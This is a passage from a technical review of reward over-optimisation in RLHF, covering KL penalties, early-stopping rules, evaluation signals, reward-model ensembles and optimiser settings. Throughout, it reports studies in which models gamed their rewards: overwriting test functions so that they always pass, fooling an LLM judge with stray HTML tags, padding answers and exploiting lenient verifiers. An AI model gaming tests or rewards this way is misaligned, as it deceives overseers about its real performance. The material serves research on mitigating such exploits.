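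*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a programming experiment. Without regularisation, a model learned to replace the test function with one that always passes, and in one setting 49.8% of responses combined this exploit with a wrong solution. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the exploit but also kept accuracy within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. The paper's own regulariser suppressed the exploit while preserving the accuracy gain, so the trade-off was not inherent in the task.

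Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, offer a reason why limiting KL divergence is a crude defence. Their proxy agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of response pairs when the responses used only tokens that were plausible in context according to the reward model's training data, and on 58.1% when they did not. When they penalised the implausible tokens directly, the gold reward kept rising at KL divergences where every KL-penalised policy they tried had begun to overoptimise. So the curve of gold reward against KL can change, but it changed when they controlled which tokens the policy used, not just how far it moved from the initial policy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that a tighter KL limit still leaves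 the policy maximising the same faulty proxy.

Retraining the reward model on fresh human labels should also raise the curve. If developers divide the same total distance into k equal stages and retrain before each one, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an additional gold reward of b·d·log k. With b = 0.10 and d = 7.4, two stages would add about 0.5 to the earlier peak of 0.74. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up.

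Other sources disagree that a KL penalty is equivalent to early stopping. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence, though training may need more steps to reach that divergence. Gao and colleagues instead measured a wider gap between proxy and gold reward with a higher penalty.

The penalty can also prevent training from collapsing, which is a separate effect from stopping early. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training without a KL penalty easily collapsed, and that a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented this. At that coefficient, a divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by only 0.01 points, so the penalty can hardly have kept the policy close to the base. It may have mattered only when the policy suddenly moved very far. Such a collapse need not involve reward-model exploitation.

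The most direct challenge comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. If the penalty did nothing more than early stopping, it should have added little. Instead, it raised the final win rate at every model size:

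| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Early stopping only | Early stopping and KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

The comparison is slightly biased towards the penalty, because Ackermann and colleagues tried several coefficients and kept the best, while the unpenalised runs had no coefficient to tune. They also did not compare the policies at equal KL divergence in this experiment. In a separate summarisation experiment, they plotted gold reward against KL divergence and found that periodically resetting the reference policy gave a better trade-off between the two than they could reach with a fixed penalty.

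A difference in training method may explain part of the conflict with the earlier result. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch. Clipping never takes effect in that case, because the policy at the start of the update is the one that generated the batch. Their unpenalised runs therefore lacked the implicit penalty that Gao and colleagues' runs had, so an explicit penalty could make more difference.

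Their mathematics experiments suggest that the type of reward also matters. When a rule checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered a 0.5B model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and made almost no difference to a 1.5B model. When a small language model judged the answers, the 1.5B model started at 37.5% and rose to 55.5% with the penalty, but fell to 1.9% without it. But much of that gap could come from training for too long. In the 0.5B run with the same judge and no regularisation, accuracy peaked early, then fell as the model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags.

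## Can training be stopped in time without seeing the true reward?

Early stopping works only if developers know roughly when the true reward peaks. Gao and colleagues could fit a curve to the true reward because they had a gold model to score the policy throughout training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that needs only the proxy reward and an upper bound on how wrong the proxy is. If the bound is correct, training stops before the true reward falls. Nobody knows such a bound for a language model, so developers have to use rougher signals.

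### Policies as points in a polytope

Karwowski and colleagues study Markov decision processes, in which a policy observes a state, picks an action and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The occupancy measure of a policy π records how often it takes each action in each state, with a discount factor γ that gives later steps less weight:

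η(s, a) = Σ_t γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t).

The policy's average total reward is J = Σ η(s, a) · R(s, a), which is linear in the occupancy measure η. The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. In the simplest case, there is a single prompt and each complete response is one action. The occupancy measure is then the list of response probabilities, and with three possible responses the polytope is a triangle.

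Some changes to a reward, such as adding a constant to every response's score, don't affect which policies are better. Projecting the reward onto the directions in which policies can differ removes these changes. The angle θ between two projected rewards measures their disagreement, and it is zero exactly when both rank all policies the same way. For a single prompt, cos θ is the ordinary correlation between the two rewards over all possible responses, weighting each response equally.

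Steepest ascent moves the occupancy measure in the available direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. Inside the polytope, this is the direction of the projected proxy, and the true reward also rises if θ is below 90°. Eventually some probability reaches zero and the path meets a side of the polytope. The path must then follow that side, where the true reward may fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.

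Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a concise answer, a padded answer and a wrong answer. Their proxy rewards are 1, 2 and −3, and their true rewards are 2, 1 and −3. The correlation is 13/14, so θ is 21.8°. From equal probabilities, steepest ascent goes through these points:

| | Concise | Padded | Wrong | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
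| Meets the side | 4/9 | 5/9 | 0 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy and true rewards both rise while the policy is learning to produce fewer wrong answers. Once it produces none, it can raise the proxy reward only by replacing concise answers with padded ones, which lowers the true reward.

### When to stop

Theorem 1 compares any two policies A and B. For θ up to 90°, some reward within an angle θ of the proxy ranks A above B if and only if

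(J₁(B) − J₁(A)) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ · ‖M·R₁‖.

Here J₁ is the average proxy reward, M·R₁ is the projected proxy reward, and the double bars denote length. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of movement. If the movement makes an angle α with the projected proxy, this gain equals cos α · ‖M·R₁‖. A true reward at an angle θ from the proxy can be at an angle of up to α + θ from the direction of movement. In that worst case, the true reward falls if α + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently if cos α < sin θ.

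Corollary 1 turns this into a rule: stop at the first policy whose next step would gain less proxy reward per unit of movement than sin θ · ‖M·R₁‖. Under steepest ascent the gain per unit never increases, so once it is below the threshold it stays there. Of all policies along the path, the one where training stops has the highest guaranteed true reward, according to the corollary. (The paper's pseudocode appears to have the inequality reversed. Taken literally, it would stop before the first step.)

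In the example, the projected proxy has length 3.74 and the threshold is 1.39. The proxy reward rises by 3.74 per unit of movement along the first stretch and by 0.71 along the second. Because 0.71 is below the threshold, training stops at the side, where the true reward peaks. A developer who wrongly believed that θ was at most 10° would use a threshold of 0.65, which is below 0.71, and would train to the end.

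The rule is pessimistic because it protects against every true reward within the angle θ of the proxy. If the proxy in the example had been exactly right, stopping at the side would have given up 0.44 of a possible 2 points. Karwowski and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how far the stopped policy can fall short of the best one. In the original example, this limit is about 3.8 points and the actual shortfall is 0.56, so the limit is of little practical use there.

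### What the rule costs in small environments

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of rewards at random and blended each pair in varying proportions to produce ten proxies at different angles from the true reward. They then computed the policy at each of a series of optimisation strengths using value iteration, an exact planning method, rather than policy gradients.

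The experiments gave 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and it never did so with the stopping rule. The peak tended to come earlier and the drop to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward.

In exchange, the rule gave up true reward, with average losses ranging from 10% in the random environments to 44% in a grid with a cliff. In the random environments the median loss was only about 0.1%, so most of that average came from a minority of cases. In every type of environment, stopping early failed to improve the final true reward in at least about three quarters of cases, which is unsurprising because the true reward did not drop in four fifths of the experiments.

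### Why the guarantee is hard to use for language models

If the assumed θ is too small, the policy can end up as bad as one trained without a stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the reward-learning method and the amount of data, or from expert judgements of the true reward. The rule doesn't need the true reward during training, but choosing a trustworthy θ probably requires true-reward data beforehand.

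A commenter on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the blog post that introduced the paper, objected that proxies usually fail by breaking down completely in new situations, though they are often good approximations in familiar ones. The commenter's example is a reward for dead snakes, which worked as a proxy for getting rid of snakes until people started farming them. A bound on θ assumes that this kind of breakdown is limited.

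The rule is harder still to apply to language models, because the angle gives every possible response equal weight and almost all token sequences are gibberish. A reward model's performance on ordinary responses is therefore very weak evidence about θ. The rule also becomes too strict. Suppose one sequence in a million were plausible text, and proxy scores varied about equally on plausible and implausible text. A policy that moved probability only among plausible responses could then have a cos α of at most about 0.001, and the rule would stop training at the first step unless θ was below 0.06°. Excluding implausible text from the calculation would avoid this, but would also exclude any exploits that consist of such text.

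Estimating occupancy measures also takes a lot of computation. Karwowski and colleagues say that sampled runs can approximate them, though the estimates may be noisy. Even in their small environments, they couldn't compute the steepest path exactly, so they approximated it with regularised policies. Another commenter on the blog post thought that reinforcement learning on language models was probably too different from the paper's model for its conclusions to carry over directly.

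The rule may be more useful for deciding when to collect more data. Karwowski and colleagues describe, but don't test, a variant in which training pauses when the next step might lower some possible true reward, then resumes with a more accurate proxy and a smaller θ. They prove that this reaches the best policy if the proxy can be made as accurate as necessary, which again requires true-reward data.

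### Held-out judgements

The most direct practical signal is a separate, periodic evaluation with people or a stronger model as judges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends held-out human judgements because a high reward-model score is not enough evidence of quality. These judgements are true-reward data, or an approximation to it, and detecting a small decline requires many of them. If a policy's win rate falls from 60% to 58%, each of the two checkpoints needs about 4,800 comparisons for the fall to exceed twice its standard error.

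Using a stronger model as the judge is cheaper, but it may share the proxy's errors, such as a preference for long answers. If developers use the judge's scores only to choose a stopping point from perhaps 20 checkpoints, training has little opportunity to exploit errors that the proxy doesn't share.

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose stopping training after two consecutive falls in the evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint. They tested this rule on simulated training curves, not real RLHF runs. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then declined. In the rest, it kept rising, with some noise. The rule caught 99% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the rising ones. A rule that stopped training when the training loss levelled off needed no true-reward data, but it caught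 only 38% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 25% of the rising ones, because the loss levelled off in both kinds of run.

These rates depend on how the simulator generates its curves, but the effect of the evaluation interval should carry over to real training. Evaluating every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating every 30% saved under 1%, because there was rarely time for two falls before the end. Stopping a little late usually does little harm when the decline is as gradual as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but it does more when an exploit spreads quickly. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had first trained on data containing some exploits began reinforcement learning with an exploitation rate near zero, but learned to exploit the reward within 100 steps. For two of the models, the rate peaked at 80–90%.

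### Disagreement among reward models

Disagreement among several reward models can be measured without any true-reward data beyond the comparisons used to train them. Coste and colleagues built it into the reward instead of using it as a stopping signal. In best-of-N sampling, they saw no overoptimisation when they used the lowest score or subtracted a multiple of the variance from the average score. Averaging alone still led to overoptimisation when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

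The same disagreement could serve as a warning during training. If the reward models' scores for the policy's responses spread further apart, the policy has probably moved towards text that at least some of the models score unreliably. But disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share. For example, if the comparison data favour long answers, every reward model trained on them will probably reward padding.

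*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the resources an ensemble needs by using one reward model with three output layers instead of three separate reward models. This also reduced overoptimisation under PPO. Because the three outputs share almost all their parameters, they may also share more errors than separate models would.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tested early stopping in actual RLHF runs, using its own reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The policy stopped early had a higher win rate than both a fully trained policy with the same kind of reward model and a policy trained with a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, so the result still depends on a proxy for the true reward.

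### A limit for best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling has no training run to stop, but developers can limit N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces HedgeTune, a method for finding the setting at which further selection starts to do harm. Developers can't find this point from the proxy reward alone, because that reward keeps rising with N.

A labelled sample is enough to calculate the best N. Rank the base policy's responses by proxy reward, and let v(u) be the average true reward of responses at rank u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The average true reward of best-of-N is then

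∫ v(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, from 0 to 1.

Suppose best-of-n sampling selects the response that the reward model scores highest, and u is a response's rank under that model, scaled from 0 to 1. The true reward equals u for the lower 99% of responses, and the top 1% are exploits worth nothing. The average true reward of the selected response is 0.49 with one sample, rises to 0.81 with ten, and falls to 0.36 with 100. Developers who labelled 1,000 randomly sampled responses with their true reward would find about ten exploits, enough to notice the problem. Best-of-n needs these labels only once, but during training developers would have to keep collecting them because the policy's responses keep changing.

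### Detecting and predicting onset

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied when exploitation begins by creating training runs in which they knew when it began. One language model judged Qwen3-4B's responses, and a second added 0.5 points whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation tended to start earlier for features that already occurred more often in successful responses.

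They then gave training logs to a detection agent based on a language model. The agent had access to the prompts, grading criteria, responses and proxy scores, but not the scores without the bonus, so it used no true-reward data. Its best version compared early and late checkpoints and located the onset of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that looked at each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise false alarms. Because the agent relies on late checkpoints, it is better suited to finding a checkpoint to return to than to stopping training in time.

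*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) instead predicts the onset of exploitation before training starts. Its simulator tracks how likely the policy is to solve each programming problem, exploit the tests or do neither. It learns from earlier runs how a reward for one of these behaviours on one problem changes the probabilities on others. After being fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator was used to predict when at least half of a 4-billion-parameter model's responses would be exploits. Across eight training setups, the error in the predicted median onset was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same setup.

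A higher rate of exploitation before training didn't reliably mean an earlier onset, so measuring only the base policy isn't enough to choose a stopping time. The simulator needs a label for every response in the earlier runs. Deng and colleagues obtained these labels with hidden tests and rules for recognising known exploits. The simulator can't predict an exploit that never appeared in those runs. Stopping when half of all responses are exploits is already late, although the simulator also predicts the whole course of exploitation up to that point.

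### Rare exploits with extreme rewards

All of these signals work only if some time passes between the first exploit and serious damage. In the earlier example, one sampled response with a reward of 2,000 raised an exploit's probability from one in a million to about one in 400. Sampling the exploit again would raise it to about 86%. Even if developers evaluated 200 responses between those two updates, they would have a 61% chance of seeing no exploit.

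Karwowski and colleagues' rule would probably not help either. Suppose the true rewards of a million possible responses have a standard deviation of 1, and a proxy is exactly right except for one response that it scores at 2,000. The actual θ is about 63°. Developers who estimated it from 10,000 labelled responses would have a 99% chance of missing the exploit and concluding that θ is zero. The rule would then let training continue until the policy gave only the exploit.

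Developers can at least undo the damage to the policy by returning to a checkpoint saved before the first exploit. If they then continue training with new random samples, the policy has only about a 23% chance of sampling the exploit again in the next 1,000 steps.

Under catastrophic Goodhart, the true reward might never fall below the base policy's level, so a rule that stops training when evaluation scores fall might never trigger. Comparing the proxy reward with the evaluation score could still reveal the problem, because only the proxy reward would rise.

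Disagreement among reward models can help before the first update. If one reward model gives a response 2,000 points and another gives it 1, using the lower score removes the incentive to repeat it, without any new true-reward data. This fails if every reward model gives the exploit an extremely high score.

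## Do the optimiser and its settings change how far a reward model is exploited?

In the running example, one sampled response with a reward of 2,000 raised an exploit's probability from one in a million to about one in 400. That calculation assumed that nothing reduced the reward's effect on the policy. Many training recipes rescale rewards, cap the length of the gradient, limit how far each token's probability can move, or train only a small add-on to the model. Developers mostly use these measures for stability or to save memory, but they also change how strongly an exploit can affect the policy.

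### What limits a single update

The table applies some common settings to that update, one at a time, with the step size fixed at 1:

| Setting | Push on the exploit's logit | Exploit's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of 256, no other limit | 7.8 | 1 in 400 |
| Batch of 1,024 | 2.0 | 7 in a million |
| Gradient length capped at 1 | about 1 | 2.7 in a million |
| Reward capped at 10 | 0.04 | 1.04 in a million |
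| Rewards normalised in groups of 8 | 0.01 | 1.01 in a million |

In a larger batch, a single response that exploits the reward model has less influence on the update because it is averaged with more responses. A larger batch doesn't change the chance of sampling an exploit over a fixed total number of responses, and developers lose the benefit if they raise the learning rate along with the batch size.

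Gradient-norm clipping shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit, but keeps its direction the same. If one response that exploits the reward model dominates the gradient from a batch of 256, nearly all of the clipped step still reinforces the exploit, and the other 255 responses have almost no influence on the step.

A lower learning rate shrinks every update, including those from good answers. When steps are small, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps produces nearly the same policy, so lowering the learning rate mostly has the same effect as stopping earlier. It offers separate protection only when a single update would otherwise change the policy a lot.

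PPO's ratio clipping commonly limits the rise in each token's probability to about 20% per batch. If an exploit depends on one unlikely token, going from one in a million responses to half of them takes at least 72 batches, even if every batch contains the exploit. If the rise is spread over 20 tokens, the whole response can become 38 times more likely per batch, so four batches are enough. A single large update can also overshoot the limit, because clipping removes a token's gradient only after the token has passed it.

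### An accidental bound in GRPO

GRPO samples a group of G responses to each prompt and gives each response the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Whatever the rewards are, the advantages sum to 0 and their squares sum to G. Suppose one response has advantage a. The other G − 1 advantages then sum to −a, and their squares sum to at least a²/(G − 1), the value when they are all equal. Therefore

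a² + a²/(G − 1) ≤ G, which gives a ≤ √(G − 1).

For G = 8 the limit is 2.65. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) gives the same limit. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives 2.47 because it uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G.

After normalisation, a reward of 2,000 among seven zeros reaches the same limit as a reward of 1 among seven zeros. However heavy the tail of the reward distribution, the normalised reward cannot exceed this limit. In the running example, the exploit's average growth rate falls from 0.002 to about 0.0000026. The limit is higher in larger groups, at 7.9 for 64 responses. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their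 rewards.

The outlier still does some harm because it inflates the group's standard deviation. Two ordinary responses whose rewards differ by 1 point get advantages only 0.0015 apart, so the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt about which ordinary responses are better.

Normalisation also magnifies small differences. If seven responses have equal rewards and the eighth scores 0.01 higher, the eighth again gets an advantage of 2.65. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* warns that when the differences in a group are no larger than the noise in the rewards, the noise determines which responses get a full-sized push. With a learned reward model, the small difference could come from a slight bias towards length, in which case eight equally good answers would produce a strong push towards padding.

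The division also speeds up rare exploits of a pass/fail reward. A lone success among eight responses has an advantage of 0.875 before the division and about three times that after it. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similar factor for groups of 8, and up to 10 for groups of 64 to 128. Normalisation therefore protects against enormous rewards, but when rewards are bounded, it partly undoes the slow growth of rare exploits.

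Some variants of GRPO drop the division by the group's standard deviation. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), Liu and colleagues designed Dr. GRPO without it because it biases training according to each question's difficulty. Under Dr. GRPO, a reward of 2,000 in a group with seven zeros has an advantage of 1,750. A pass/fail reward can't produce such an outlier, but a developer who uses Dr. GRPO with an unbounded reward model needs some other limit, such as a cap on the reward.

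The bound also doesn't help against exploits that are already common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) measured the proxy and true reward in small GRPO runs, with eight responses per prompt and a verifier that accepted some wrong answers. At the start, exploits made up 56.2% of the responses the verifier accepted. After only 320 sampled responses, the verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five random seeds showed the same pattern.

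### Adam, SGD and sparse updates

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a step equal to the gradient times the learning rate. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of recent squared gradients. Its step is the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second.

Adam also limits the effect of outliers. With the usual settings, a new gradient contributes 10% of its value to the running average of gradients and 0.1% of its square to the running average of squared gradients. One enormous gradient after many small ones therefore moves a parameter by at most 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2 times the learning rate, in that step. Later steps bring the total to about 32 times the learning rate as the first average decays. Under SGD, the movement would be proportional to the reward.

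But Adam also enlarges steps in directions with small gradients, which may weaken the rarity barrier. In the softmax table with exact gradients, a rare response's logit moves slowly because its gradient contains the factor p_i. Adam divides by the gradient's typical size, which contains the same factor, so the logits of rare and common responses move at about the same speed. The effect is probably much weaker in a language model, because it has no separate parameter for each response and training still has to sample an exploit before reinforcing it.

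Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO, using either SGD or AdamW, a common version of Adam. On six mathematics and science benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0% with SGD and 69.5% with AdamW. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 56.8% with SGD and 58.2% with AdamW, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.6% with SGD and 27.6% with AdamW. These differences mean little, because some of the benchmarks are so small that one answer changes the score by more than 3 points.

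AdamW changed 8.7% of Qwen3-8B's parameters by more than 0.00001, while SGD changed about 0.01% by that much. Accounting for 99% of the squared size of the changes also took less than a third as many independent directions for SGD as for AdamW. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that many updates are so small that 16-bit arithmetic rounds them away, and that Adam makes some of them large enough to avoid this.

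SGD needed a learning rate of about 0.1, compared with 0.000001 for AdamW. In a sweep on Qwen3-8B, rates of 0.1 and 1 led to similar final training rewards, 0.01 did worse, and 10 made training collapse. Because the rewards came from checking answers and the study measured accuracy and parameter movement, it doesn't show whether SGD would widen or narrow the gap between a faulty reward model's score and the true reward.

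One of its measurements is relevant to how far a policy drifts. At step 50 of a GRPO run, the new gradient was almost unrelated to the average of earlier gradients, with a cosine similarity of −0.007, compared with 0.997 in supervised training. If updates had no direction in common, KL divergence would grow in proportion to the number of steps, whereas Gao and colleagues observed it growing with the square of the number of steps under PPO. But sampling noise could hide a small, consistent drift that dominates over thousands of steps.

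Sparse updates also occur with Adam-like optimisers. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training such as DPO. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters stayed the same, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised training. Repeating two training runs while updating only the parameters that had changed gave almost identical results.

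The main cause of sparse parameter updates appears to be training on text that the policy is likely to write. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of parameters unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping from a GRPO run made hardly any difference (68.8% unchanged, compared with 69.8%).

The study measured parameters and task accuracy, not exploitation, so it isn't evidence that the policy can't learn exploits. The same small subnetwork that learns to solve problems could learn to pad answers. Even 0.01% of an 8-billion-parameter model is 800,000 parameters. The updates were also nearly full-rank, so they weren't confined to a few directions within each weight matrix.

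### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does confine them. It freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to some of the weight matrices. In place of a d-by-d matrix W, the model uses

W + (α/k) · B · A,

where B has k columns, A has k rows, and α sets the scale. With d = 4,096 and a rank k of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This limits the kinds of change that are possible, but not their size.

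Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, trained LLaMA 7B with LoRA and PPO. A pool of language models judged its answers against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Its win rate was 37.0% before reinforcement learning. After 100 steps, it was 47.5% with a KL penalty and 48.2% without one. Sun et al. suggest that LoRA regularises training enough to make the penalty unnecessary.

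The other measurements are less favourable. By step 180, the KL divergence was about six times as high without a penalty as with the standard one. On a separate test that asked for biographies, removing the penalty lengthened responses by 27%, from 171 to 218 tokens, and lowered the share of correct facts from 39.4% to 38.4%. If the judges rated long answers higher, as language-model judges often do, the win rate could have stayed stable despite some padding.

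Across Sun and colleagues' runs, win rates fell markedly once the divergence passed about 0.12 per token, but the proxy reward kept rising until about 0.16, so overoptimisation still happens with LoRA. They lacked the resources to train the full model without a penalty, so they couldn't test whether LoRA was the reason that removing the penalty did so little harm.

Later work gives little reason to expect a low rank to prevent exploitation. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites evidence that LoRA performs about as well as full training in reinforcement learning even at minimal ranks, perhaps because rewards convey little information. An adapter that small may also be able to learn a simple exploit.

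*Structure Over Scale* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems with GRPO at different ranks. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64, then fell to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. All the runs used the same random seed and protocol, which may have been unsuitable for high ranks. Accuracy alone can't show whether the high-rank models exploited the reward or failed to train.

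### Sweeps that measured quality

Few studies have varied these settings and also tracked response quality. *ODIN* (2024) comes closest to a direct test for RLHF. It trained all the parameters of Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with PPO under many combinations of learning rate, clipping range, KL coefficient, reward cap and number of responses collected between policy refreshes. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' responses with the original model's. Because both GPT-4 and the reward model tend to prefer long answers, *ODIN* compared the best scores at each response length. This method measures exploitation indirectly and covers padding, but it could miss other exploits.

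Gao and colleagues suspected that PPO's clipping restrains overoptimisation but never varied it. In *ODIN*, a narrower clipping range improved the win score by about 2.5 points at a given length, but when the reward was also capped, the widest and narrowest ranges both did better than the middle one. Making more updates on each set of responses, so that most of the data came from a slightly older policy, led to longer answers and lower scores near the original length. The best results there came from on-policy training, in which clipping has no effect. The sweep included three learning rates, but *ODIN* doesn't report their separate effect.

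The evidence for capping the reward is somewhat stronger. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) measured both proxy reward and win rate under PPO, and found that a lower cap reduced exploitation and improved the win rate. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect. *ODIN* also found that some caps helped, but they needed careful tuning, and a very low one hindered learning.

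Evidence on learning rate and batch size is thinner. Deng and colleagues measured exploitation directly and found that its onset shifted when they changed the learning rate or the number of sampled responses, but a later onset may only mean slower training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reduced PPO's batch size and number of iterations in four simulated environments, including traffic control and glucose monitoring, and training on the proxy still consistently led to exploitation. The study compared proxy and true rewards, but the researchers chose the smaller settings to save time and checked that exploitation persisted, so it did not independently test the effect of batch size.

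In *ODIN*, correcting the reward model worked better than tuning the optimiser. The original reward model matched human preferences 86.8% of the time when people preferred the longer answer, but only 39.3% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. *ODIN* trained a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, and used only the quality score for reinforcement learning. At almost every response length, the resulting policies scored higher than the best policies trained with the original reward model, even though those came from a search that covered more settings and included reward caps and length penalties.

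## Does gradient training avoid exploits by preferring flat maxima?

Clipping, normalisation and small learning rates limit how strongly one response can push the policy, but they don't bias training towards one maximum of the proxy reward over another. Finite step sizes might create such a bias. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) showed that they make gradient descent behave as if its objective contained a small penalty on steepness, which steers training towards flat solutions. If exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, this bias would keep training away from some of them.

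### The penalty hidden in a finite step

Let J be the average proxy reward, ∇J its gradient with respect to the parameters θ, and H the matrix of its second derivatives. Gradient ascent with step size h moves from θ to θ + h·∇J. A path that followed the gradient continuously for a time h would instead reach

θ + h·∇J + (h²/2)·H·∇J,

apart from terms of order h³. The extra term appears because the gradient changes along the way. H·∇J is half the gradient of ‖∇J‖², so the extra term equals (h²/4)·∇‖∇J‖². A finite step leaves it out, and therefore lands where a continuous path would land if it climbed a slightly different objective:

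J − (h/4)·‖∇J‖².

Climbing this objective for a time h adds −(h²/4)·∇‖∇J‖², which cancels the extra term. Barrett and Dherin derived the result for a loss, where the penalty has a plus sign. After one step, the approximation error is of order h³, compared with h² for the original objective.

Barrett and Dherin illustrate the effect with a model that has two weights, a and b, and predicts a·b·x. Suppose the data require a·b = 1 and the loss is (1 − a·b)²/2. The points (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) both have zero loss. The squared gradient is 2·(a² + b²) times the loss, so at the same small loss it is about eight times as large near (4, 0.25) as near (1, 1). The hidden penalty therefore favours paths that end near (1, 1), and they found that larger steps led to flatter solutions with smaller weights. In the earlier example, where the data required w₁ + 2·w₂ = 5, the squared gradient is 20 times the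 loss everywhere, so all solutions are equally flat and the penalty doesn't favour any of them.

The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it changes the path of training without removing any maximum. Barrett and Dherin point out that it doesn't help training escape a local optimum. A policy that has already reached a maximum that exploits the reward model would stay there.

In one set of experiments with image classifiers, larger learning rates led to smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. But test accuracy measures how well a model generalises, and exploits such as padding generalise too. Using flatness as a defence against exploitation requires a separate argument that connects flatness to the reward model's errors.

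### Size and sign at RLHF learning rates

Ackermann and colleagues, who make that argument, used a learning rate of 0.000003 in most of their runs. The coefficient h/4 is then 0.00000075, so a gradient of length 1 incurs a penalty of less than a millionth of a point of reward. This figure applies to plain gradient steps. For stochastic gradient descent, *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) gives the same formula for each batch's gradient. Mukherjee and colleagues needed a learning rate of about 0.1 to train language models with stochastic gradient descent, which would make the coefficient 0.025, large enough to matter.

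Ackermann and colleagues used Adam, whose hidden term is different. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derived it for training on the full dataset. When the gradients are not too small, Adam behaves as if the loss contained the additional term

(h/2) · [ (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) − (1 + β₂)/(1 − β₂) ] · ‖g‖₁.

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old values fade from Adam's two running averages. At the common values of 0.9 and 0.999, which Ackermann and colleagues also used, the bracket is 19 − 1,999 and the whole term is −990·h·‖g‖₁. Because the term is negative, it works against shrinking the gradient and so biases Adam towards steep regions. In image-classification experiments with full-batch Adam, Cattaneo and colleagues found that models generalised worse when the formula predicted a stronger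 bias of this kind.

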